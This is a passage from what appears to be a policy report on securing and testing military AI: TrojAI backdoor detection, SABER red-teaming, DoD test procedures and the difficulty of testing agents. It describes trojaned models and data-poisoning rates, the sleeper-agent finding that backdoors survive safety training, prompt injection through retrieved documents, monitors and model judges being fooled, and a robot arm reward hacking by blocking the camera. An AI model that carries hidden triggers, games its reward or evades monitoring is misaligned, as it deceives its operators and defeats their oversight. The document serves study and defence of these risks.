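Unlike GARD, which dealt with attackers who manipulate a finished model's inputs, TrojAI dealt with attackers who tamper with the model itself. A model altered in this way, called a trojan, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. IARPA's example is a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A saboteur could train it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because the patch would rarely appear in them.

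An attacker may need to corrupt very little of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), cites successful attacks that poisoned 1 per cent of the data, and in some settings 0.005 per cent. Many organisations also start with a model trained by someone else, and cannot see its training data. TrojAI therefore asked its teams to judge a finished model without knowing how it was trained.

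They developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the detector can learn from models known to be clean or sabotaged. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find a possible trigger. For an image classifier, a program takes each label, such as "civilian", and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but was arguably more successful in the competition, especially as the models grew.

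Teams entered the competition by sending NIST their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without an internet connection on models the teams could not see. Over the programme the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models covered image recognition, language, cybersecurity and simple game-playing agents, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

The usual score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In a 2024 round on large language models, four teams scored a perfect 1, but the test set contained only 12 models, and the triggers in the sabotaged ones worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely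 and at worst was roughly as bad as guessing. In an earlier round on smaller language models, weaker triggers had made little difference.

A real attacker might well choose a weaker trigger. A trigger that works only 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). A perfect score against strong triggers is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

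Detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models can have "natural trojans", which are accidental shortcuts like the launcher classifier's reliance on trees. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. Natural trojans made detection harder, but they also mean that some of the same methods can help find ordinary flaws.

After a trojan is found, retraining and similar repairs can weaken it, but they may also make the model perform worse, and nobody can be certain that the trojan is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the range of possible text inputs is so large and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

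TrojAI has ended, and its final report came out in January 2026. The report says the programme felt as if it was "ending too soon", with larger models and agents still largely unexamined. It also says that scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attacks of this kind on widely used systems. That is mildly reassuring, though the scans relied on the same imperfect detectors.

### AIQ and SABER: measuring and attacking whole systems

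If a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen images, its true error rate is probably below 1 per cent on images of the same kind, but the calculation does not apply to other kinds of image. DARPA launched its AI Quantified programme (AIQ) in 2024 to seek mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, including when success on one set of problems will carry over to others. Such guarantees would be very useful to a buyer, but they would hold only under stated assumptions, which an enemy would try to break.

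DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or tidy physical settings, so the security risks of AI systems on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the enemy, and to test its attacks on autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

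*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned exercises in which a red team will attack AI systems. The team may combine physical tricks, manipulated inputs, hacking and electronic warfare such as jamming. It can attack anywhere from the sensors to the training database, as long as the effect is to make the AI fail. In one exercise, it will try to slow down a self-driving vehicle on rough ground. In the other, it will try to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments.

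The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled so they can be combined, and the θ's are weights that add to 1. A lower P, T or C gives a higher R. The plan is to raise R above its starting value by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

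Suppose the three weights are equal and the first attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres a second to 8, so that P is 0.8. If T and C are also 0.8, R is 1.25, and a 40 per cent improvement would raise it to 1.75. The red team could reach that by cutting T and C to about 0.46 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper, faster attacks are dangerous, but a commander would need to see P, T and C separately to know what had changed.

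SABER is in its early stages. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026, and in May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The exercises concentrate on AI that perceives and classifies, so even good results would provide little evidence about general-purpose models.

### Outside the United States

Australia's part in HACMS, which DARPA paid for, is the best-documented foreign contribution to this research. CSIRO, the national science agency that had absorbed NICTA, presents the work in *Starting 2017 off strong* as a way to secure critical systems of all kinds, military or civilian. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group has published a method for identifying ethical risks in military AI projects. In Britain, Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute set up a Defence Centre for AI Research in 2022, which studies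 the limits of AI among other subjects. Public sources give less detail about this British and Australian work than about the American programmes, including about trials and their results.

### Money for alignment

HACMS, GARD, TrojAI and SABER all assume that an enemy is attacking the system. That is a natural assumption for defence agencies, but an AI system can be misaligned without anyone attacking it.

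The research still overlaps, because a model that hides a wrong objective during tests looks much like one with a hidden trigger. CNAS describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave badly when given a trigger, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Reese and colleagues add that training on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the problem instead of fixing it.

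TrojAI also funded some interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Its evaluators fed language models text with and without a trigger and recorded the models' activations, the numbers computed at each layer. They averaged the activations from cases where the trigger had worked and subtracted the average from all other cases. The further a new input's activations lie in the direction of this difference, the more likely it is that the trojan is active.

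At the best layer, this simple test scored 0.935 on average, on the same scale as the detectors. It scored 0.998 for trojans trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the planted response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal usually appeared within the first few layers, well before the model produced its answer, so an operator could in principle use it to stop a bad response. However, the evaluators needed examples of the trigger to find the direction, and a real defender would not usually have them.

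Another TrojAI method was designed to turn a suspected trigger into a picture that people could recognise. In a competition, 100 people looked at the results and chose from eight possible answers. They identified a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's SABER contracts of 2026 fund robustness research, but the agency had announced that programme in March 2025, four months before the plan. Spending on alignment and interpretability is harder to trace. Contract notices can reveal very little about the research they cover. The one for BAE Systems explains at length why DARPA chose that type of contract, but does not describe the research. A tally of such notices could therefore miss relevant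 work, and the plan's effect on defence spending is unclear.

CNAS wants DARPA, IARPA and the civilian National Science Foundation to fund more basic alignment research. It acknowledges that developers have a commercial reason to do some of this work, but expects competition to leave the rest underfunded. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, supported CNAS's paper, so readers may expect it to favour such spending.

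The case for defence funding is strongest for problems peculiar to defence. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model may have to withhold secrets from a user without clearance, help deceive an enemy or support a lawful attack, and must not carry those behaviours into other work. CNAS notes that there has been little research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It recommends building realistic test environments and running exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its own operators. The new university institutes ordered by Congress could help build the test environments. A civilian developer has little reason to replicate a classified command network, and may not have the clearance to do so.

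The case for defence funding is less clear for alignment in general, because Anthropic's experiment shows that companies already study the problem, and CNAS itself reports that some newer models misbehaved less than their predecessors. Defence money would add most by paying for independent tests of companies' methods, like those NIST provided for TrojAI's contractors.

### Secrecy and weapons

Critics of defence funding object that it makes research secret and improves weapons as much as safety. Three programmes have been more open than the first objection suggests. HACMS and GARD released their tools. NIST has published much of TrojAI's data, including models that were surplus or had not met its standards, which it released with a warning about their quality. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* counts more than 150 academic publications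 from TrojAI, though Peraton was one of the contractors. MeriTalk reports that Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended this openness by comparing it with cryptography, arguing that technology improves when outsiders are free to attack it.

Researchers outside the programme have used TrojAI's published data. In an interview with AFCEA, a defence technology association, Reese gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, which used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. The institute also works with British defence, so this reuse was not purely civilian. The final report says that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard resource for researchers, but that the programme engaged less with the wider research community than its leaders had hoped.

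SABER will probably be less open. Bastian's plan divides the work into parts with different levels of secrecy, some of it classified. Secrecy makes sense here, because a published list of ways to stop a military vehicle would help attackers. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether the red team did its job well, or whether anyone fixed the weaknesses it found. DARPA could publish its test methods and the general types of weakness without identifying the vulnerable systems.

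The objection about weapons is harder to answer. The Little Bird stood in for a helicopter that American special forces use, and DARPA also funded the AI that flew the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet. A helicopter that enemies cannot hijack is safer for its crew and for people on the ground, but also more useful in an attack. The problem is clearest with SABER's drone, whose developers are adding AI so that it can complete a reconnaissance or strike mission even when jamming cuts off its operator. If the red team's work makes the drone more robust, an enemy will find it harder to confuse, but its own commander may still be unable to call it back.

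## How a military tests an AI system before using it

Research on attacks and defences helps soldiers only if someone tests each system before soldiers rely on it. A hypothetical detector that marks military vehicles in drone images for an analyst to check would be one of the easier AI systems to test, because it would have a single job and each of its answers would be either right or wrong. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the US Department of Defense's operational tests of AI, concentrates on trained systems of this kind and excludes generative AI until the department has mature procedures for it.

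An American test programme for the detector would run roughly as follows, though the steps overlap:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The commander's need | A written requirement with numbers that testers can check |
| Held-out data | Labelled drone images | Separate sets for training and testing, including one that the developer never sees |
| Developmental test | A trained model and test images | Error rates for each condition and a list of faults to fix |
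| Integration | The model, drone, camera, radio link and screen | Error rates and delays for the whole system |
| Red-teaming | The whole system and a red team | A list of attacks that work and what each one costs |
| Operational test | The system, real analysts and a realistic mission | Results for the analysts and the detector together |
| Decision to field | Test reports, military need, cost and schedule | Permission to use one version within stated limits, or a refusal |
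| Monitoring | Images and mistakes from real missions | Warnings, new tests and sometimes a return to an older version |

Testers cannot try every input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With ordinary equipment, engineers can often test a few points and assume that it behaves similarly in between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this assumption is unsafe for many AI models, because a small change in the input can change the answer.

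### From a need to a requirement

A requirement such as "find enemy vehicles" is too vague to test. A better one would require the detector to mark at least 90 per cent of military vehicles, and wrongly mark no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian ones, in daylight, over dry open country, from a height of 1,000 to 3,000 metres.

Even this version doesn't account for how rare military vehicles are. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the drone and only 10 are military. A detector that just meets the requirement finds 9 of them and wrongly marks about 10 civilian vehicles as military, so more than half of its marks are wrong. In a test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 99.9 per cent of the same detector's marks would be right, and a commander who saw only that figure would trust the detector too much.

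The developer also has to turn the requirement into a score that training is meant to improve. If missing a tank and wrongly marking a bus as a tank lower the score equally, training may produce a detector that endangers more buses than the commander would accept. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to find out which score the developer used and compare it with the mission's aims.

### Images the developer never sees

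The developer uses training images to teach the model and validation images to adjust it. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. The Department of Defense has developers and testers share one set of test images so that both measure the model the same way. Testers also keep a separate set to themselves, which must share no images with the other sets and should include unfamiliar conditions and some faulty inputs.

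A secret test set matters even if the developer is honest. Say a developer has 20 versions of a detector, each of which would find 90 per cent of military vehicles in the long run. If the developer tries them all on the same 100 vehicles, the best version will probably find about 95 by luck. The developer will choose that version, but its score on new images will fall back to about 90 per cent.

A random split of drone video puts near-copies of the training images in the test set, because frames taken a second apart are almost identical. Splitting the data by flight or by place avoids this. Wrong labels and a misleading mix of images are also common faults. If nearly every training image contains a tank, the model may learn to report tanks in empty fields. Engineers call this "giraffing", after models that reported giraffes where there were none because their training data contained too many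 pictures of them.

Developers who lack images of tanks in snow, for example, can generate artificial ones. These help only if they share the patterns that the model will rely on in real images, and nobody knows beforehand which patterns those are. Testers can compare the real and artificial images statistically and check whether the model scores differently on them.

### Faults in the model and on the drone

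Developmental testers look for faults while the developer can still fix them cheaply. An average score can hide the worst faults. If a detector finds 760 of 800 vehicles on open ground and 50 of 100 among trees, its overall score is 90 per cent, even though it misses half of those among trees. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a different model each time, and each test result applies only to the version tested. Sometimes the supplier does not let the government examine the model separately. Testers must then look for its weaknesses by testing the whole product, which is why they want a say in the contract.

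A model that works on an office computer may not work on a drone. Engineers often compress it to fit a smaller processor, which can change its answers. Delay can also make its answers out of date. If a vehicle is moving at 15 metres a second and its marked position takes two seconds to reach the analyst's screen, the vehicle is already 30 metres from that position.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, describes an attempt to adapt its algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the software was hard to fit to several kinds of drone, algorithms arrived late and some companies preferred their own.

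Red-teamers then attack the system. The Department of Defense requires these tests to include corrupted training data, inputs designed to deceive the system and attempts to extract information from the model. To test a tank detector, a red team might also cover tanks with netting or mud and set out wooden decoys, because tests on digital images alone will not reveal whether the detector misses a muddy tank.

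### Trials with real analysts

Operational testers give the system to the people who will use it. For a vehicle detector, they measure how many vehicles analysts find with and without it, how hard the analysts have to work and whether they notice its mistakes. These results can differ from laboratory scores. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations.

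People can trust a system too little as well as too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites a DARPA programme on AI for air combat in which expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

Another common fault is making the trial unrealistically easy. In late 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held the first of its Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to C4ISRNET, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open on an American base. This was a reasonable first trial of the link between satellite images and a missile unit, but it would be a poor test of a detector, because inflatable tanks are also standard decoys and a good detector should flag one as a possible decoy. The corps later developed Maven's software with soldiers and technology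 companies over a series of exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents that work as a success.

### What a test without mistakes proves

Suppose the testers show the detector *n* civilian vehicles and it wrongly marks none of them. If its true rate of wrong marks is *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 per cent upper bound:

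(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need the system to mark *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995, vehicles without a mistake. If it marks one wrongly, they need about 4,700 vehicles in total. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, they need about 3 million vehicles without a mistake, which would take almost six years at one vehicle a minute, day and night.

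The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand vehicles from 30 flights may not count as 3,000 trials, because all the vehicles seen on the same flight share the same light, weather and camera settings. In the extreme case where all the vehicles on each flight give the same result, *n* is 30 and the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

It also assumes that the battlefield resembles the test. Let *s* be the share of battlefield vehicles in conditions that the test left out, and *q* the rate of wrong marks in those conditions. The overall rate is then

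(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*.

Suppose tests on dry ground suggest that a detector wrongly marks at most 0.1 per cent of vehicles. If the true rate on dry ground is 0.1 per cent, but a tenth of the vehicles in actual use are in snow and the detector wrongly marks a fifth of those, the overall error rate is about 2.1 per cent, more than 20 times the upper bound from the tests. Further tests on dry ground would lower that bound but would not measure the error rate in snow. An enemy can also increase the share of vehicles seen in untested conditions, for example by moving at night or covering vehicles with nets.

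A model's success rate can vary widely between locations. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, mentions models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The review does not explain how success was measured, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### A short assurance case

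The test results do not by themselves show that the detector is fit for use. An assurance case adds an argument that links the evidence to a claim. A short one for the detector might contain three claims, all limited to daylight over dry open country:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 wrongly marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | It wrongly marked none of 3,000 in the secret test set | The camera, heights and terrain match the planned missions, and earlier versions' mistakes did not cluster by flight |
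| It finds at least 90 per cent of military vehicles | It found 920 of 1,000 in the same set | The images show the enemy's current vehicles, with a realistic share partly hidden |
| Analysts reject at least 80 per cent of its wrong marks | They rejected 176 of 200 that testers had planted | The analysts came from the units that will use the detector, worked at full pace and did not know about the planted mistakes |

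If the first and third claims hold, fewer than 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles will be misidentified by both the detector and the analyst. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. Real ones may be harder to spot, because a lorry whose crane looks like a gun barrel could fool the analyst as well as the detector.

Richard and colleagues point out that evidence comes from a particular version, under particular conditions, at chosen sample points and with chosen measures, all of which have to match the real use. If engineers compress version 4 after the test, every number in the evidence column is still true, but the argument no longer holds until someone shows that compression did not change the answers. The same problem arises if the unit moves to a snowy region. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases like these, where the claim is clear and the evidence is genuine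 but nobody has examined the link between them.

With the claims written down, testers also know what to measure, which can save time. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework for the Pentagon and present it as a way to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

### Fielding the detector and watching it

Testers produce data, and evaluators judge it against the requirement. An official, usually from outside the test organisation, then weighs the results against military need, cost and schedule and decides whether to field the detector. That official may reasonably field an imperfect detector, but should state which version the approval covers, where and when units may use it, and what change would cancel the approval.

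A common mistake is to treat security approval as proof that a system works. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon speed up security approval for models that change often, while keeping a separate test of what each model can do. It also recommends that no model be used in targeting until someone has compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

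Once a system is in use, the images it receives may gradually become less like its training data, a change engineers call drift. The Department of Defense requires programmes to plan for drift by deciding beforehand what will trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

Monitoring is harder than testing because nobody has labelled the new images. Analysts will notice some of the detector's wrong marks, but nothing records the tanks it misses. To estimate how many it misses, analysts have to search a random sample of the images in which it marked nothing, and a busy unit may neglect this.

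Maven's use in Ukraine shows how quickly conditions can change. Bateman and Manson discuss how Maven's AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. American staff gathered new images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining was probably better than using the old algorithms, but each retrained model needed new tests.

### Why the tester should be independent

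A developer wants to sell the detector, and the manager who buys it has usually promised to deliver it by a certain date. If it fails a test, both look bad. Either can bias the result without cheating, by dropping a foggy flight as "bad data", counting a doubtful mark as correct or stopping the test after a good week. An independent tester has less reason to favour the detector, and can hold the secret images without being tempted to train it on them.

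The US Air Force brought its testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems under a single organisation in 1951, partly to reduce accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). In AI testing, whoever controls the data has much influence over the result. The Department of Defense tells test agencies to withhold the independent images jointly with a "trusted agent". The programme manager helps to appoint this agent, so the buyer keeps some influence. In its guidebook, published in February 2025, the department expects testers to insist on approving these images themselves, but at that time it had not yet issued official guidance on how to check and approve data.

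Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon often relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide for newer AI, and lacks the staff to test it independently, especially since it cut its operational test office roughly in half in 2025. They want Congress to pay universities and federally funded research centres to do some of this work. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but suppliers have a conflict of interest when they provide benchmarks for their own systems, regardless of who points it out.

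Independent testers who see the detector only at the end will find faults when they are expensive to fix, and may not understand the model well enough to know where to look. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers involved from the start of development. A sensible compromise is to let some testers work closely with the developer during developmental tests, while a different team holds the secret images and runs the final trial.

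### Maven against human analysts

The best-known public figures on a military detector come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven. By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data on one map and was built mainly by the software company Palantir. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere.

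It does not give the number of images, the kinds of object, the terrain or the time analysts had. The number of images alone could change the conclusion. With 25 each, the scores would be 15 and 21, which is only weak evidence of a real difference, whereas 1,000 each would put the difference beyond reasonable doubt. Kane and Chaudhry write that both figures come from the same evaluations by the corps, but the earlier summary does not establish that the people and the machine saw the same images.

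It is also unclear whether "correctly" refers to the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its marks that were right. Missing 40 per cent of tanks would waste opportunities, but if 40 per cent of the marks were wrong, civilians could die.

Even if the gap is real, analysts might still do better with Maven than without it. If the figures are shares of objects found, and the analysts' misses are unrelated to Maven's, together they could find almost 94 per cent of objects (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). In practice they would probably miss many of the same hidden objects, and Maven's false marks would take up the analysts' time. Only a trial of analysts working with Maven could show whether it helps.

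The figures are more than two years old, and Maven may have improved a great deal since then. Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public accuracy data, although the United States used Maven heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. They recommend comparing each new version with human analysts on classified operational data.

### Testing every new version

If suppliers update models every few months, the results of a year-long test programme will always be for an old version. One answer is continuous benchmarking, which means running the same tasks on every new version and comparing the scores.

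The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Pentagon test AI systems before it awards a contract and again after fielding. The Pentagon would write benchmarks for particular regions and missions, include people working with AI in the tests, and keep the results in a central repository. It would also rely less on tests led by suppliers. The plan would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget. According to the proposal, experts have not agreed how often to test a system in use, so the Pentagon would have to study that too.

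In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common testing tool. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the request, code-named MYSTIC DEPOT. The "harness" would connect to any supplier's AI system, run tests on it and report the scores. It would have to work on unclassified and classified networks, simulate poor communications and launch automated attacks. It would also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

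The agencies also wanted new benchmarks with clear scoring and protection against suppliers who train their models to pass them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that openly available models would provide a baseline. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the tool must not favour any supplier or type of design. Companies had 13 days to respond.

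These requirements are sensible, and comparing people with and without AI would fill the main gap in the Maven figures. A civilian programme also uses data that developers have not seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

Repeated testing gradually weakens a secret benchmark, though, because the supplier learns a little about the hidden images from each score, much as the developer with 20 versions learned which one suited a particular set. The benchmark's owners therefore have to keep adding new images. A harness can rerun thousands of old images overnight, but if the detector's unit is ordered to a snowy region, someone has to photograph vehicles there and label them correctly.

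## Why these tests say less about general-purpose models and agents

A military can put general-purpose models and agents through the same test steps as the vehicle detector, but the results support weaker conclusions. Staff can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and many of its answers, such as draft plans, can't be checked against a single correct version as the detector's can. Agents are even harder to test because they choose their own sources and tools as they work.

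In an August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues tried to find where the reasoning fails. They gathered 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice could be a metric, a protocol or a required procedure, as long as the document said what it examines, when, and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the document stated or clearly implied, which left eight. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, whom they found through personal contacts.

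The paper does not include tests of any agents. Its argument is based on how agents work, and most of the literature it uses is older than military agents. Classified programmes may also have solved problems that look unsolved in public documents.

### Eight assumptions

The eight assumptions fall into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Similar situations produce similar behaviour, so one test can stand for many | An agent makes up its course of action as it goes, and similar requests can lead to very different actions |
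| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | The set can grow after the test |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour while the software version stays the same |
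| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent splits its goal into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Composability | Parts that work separately will work together | Agents send each other free text, which no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents are opaque, change over time and can act faster than people can check |

The first assumption allows testers to sample. They sort possible situations into classes, test one case from each class and treat the rest as similar. Suppose an agent recommends where to send army units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that protects it. Both proposals belong to the class "reassign one unit". A tester who samples only the first will approve a system that can leave the main force exposed.

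Inputs are a problem for security as well as for test coverage. A language model reads instructions and information through the same channel, so an enemy can hide a command in a document that an agent is likely to retrieve. Checking the document's format will not reveal the command.

Mistakes also build up over a long task. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step task would succeed about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real steps are not independent, because an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it. Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

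Composability matters when one agent hands parts of a task to others, called subagents. One subagent might plan supplies, another the strikes and a third the reconnaissance. Each plan can be sound on its own but assume a different timetable from the others, and testing the subagents separately would not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3 per cent of the attacker's requests, but the combination produced unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together, although the figure does not predict how often a command system would fail, because the attacker was exploiting the pair deliberately.

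The researchers identify supervisability as the largest gap but do not assess it, because doing so requires experiments with human operators.

### An agent that keeps a map of the sea

In one of the study's five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft and submarine sonar with reports from allies. When it detects a gap in the map, it queries whichever source seems most likely to fill it. It also keeps its memory when the officers change watch.

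Suppose testers want to know how radar jamming affects the map. They run the agent 50 times with jamming and 50 times without. In the jammed runs, the agent turns to aircraft and allied reports, so the two sets of runs differ in their sources as well as in the jamming. If the maps from the jammed runs are worse, the testers cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the other sources is the cause. If the maps are equally good, that may only be because an aircraft happened to be available.

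The agent also determines what counts as a gap. If it does not infer that a vessel may be present, it will not send a query, and the map will still look complete. Testers need an independent record of every vessel in the exercise to notice the omission.

Suppose that at two in the morning the agent infers from a faint echo that a contact is a fishing boat. It stores this inference in the same form as its observations, so the officer who takes over at four sees only the label "fishing boat" and cannot tell that no sensor confirmed it. Because its memory lists the contact as harmless, the agent spends its later queries on other contacts, which makes the mistake harder to correct if the contact is a warship.

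Nobody has changed the software, so the navy's records still show the version that passed the tests, and no rule requires new tests. The crew could wipe the memory at every change of watch to return the agent to its tested state, but would lose the continuity the navy wanted.

### Narrower claims

Current methods can't support a claim as broad as "This agent keeps an accurate map." Richard and colleagues list ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as the methods mature, and four kinds of claim stand out.

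Testers can limit a claim to a stated mission, such as one with a set area, number of vessels and list of sources. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. It works less well at sea in wartime, because an enemy will try to push the agent outside the stated conditions.

Testers can judge the steps an agent took as well as the final map. A run might fail if the agent labelled a ship correctly but never queried the one sensor that could have confirmed the label. Reading thousands of records of these steps takes a lot of labour, so some testers use another language model as the judge. In one experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, and the model judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using model judges to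 explore and to sort cases, but not to certify a system.

Some claims concern fixed rules, which a separate program can enforce by checking each of the agent's requests before it reaches a tool and blocking those that break a rule. For example, the agent might be free to read sonar data but need an officer's approval before it asks a ship to switch on its radar, which would reveal the ship's position. As with HACMS, engineers can verify a precise rule like this far more easily than a goal such as "keep the map accurate".

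Finally, testers can measure how much results vary when they run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory. If the agent mislabels between one and nine contacts per run, a new version that mislabels three in a single run is not clearly better. The study cites a finding that in seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

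Many of these methods have appeared only as preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. A programme that adopted all four would still know much more about its agent than one that relied on a single overall score.

### Why evidence needs an expiry date

Testers cannot examine memories an agent has not yet formed, so some evidence has to be collected while the agent is in service. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests and regularly give it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy labels a contact "unknown" and the agent in service labels it a fishing boat, the agent's memory is a likely cause. Finding the faulty memory requires a record of where each memory came from, which developers rarely keep.

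The frozen copy also guards against a weakness in automatic monitoring. Many monitors compare an agent's current behaviour with a baseline that is continually updated from its recent behaviour. If the agent gets slightly worse each week, the monitor may classify every week as normal.

Richard and colleagues want approval to field systems like these to end under conditions set beforehand. The conditions might include reaching a set date, adding a new tool or differing too much from the frozen copy. They also want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Nuclear power and aviation already have ways to reopen an approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree a limited range of future changes in advance.

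Nobody yet knows how much change should end an approval. A fixed expiry date is crude, because an agent could go wrong the day after a test or work well for a year, but anyone can check whether the date has passed. The crew also needs a fallback, such as the tested memory or a manual map. Without one, they will have a strong reason to ignore an expiry in the middle of a mission.

### Misalignment is more than unreliability

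The agent with the fishing boat made a mistake while still pursuing its intended goal, an accurate map. A misaligned system pursues a different goal, and CNAS describes two ways training can cause this.

In the first, called reward hacking, the system finds a way to earn a good score without doing the job. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using scores from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

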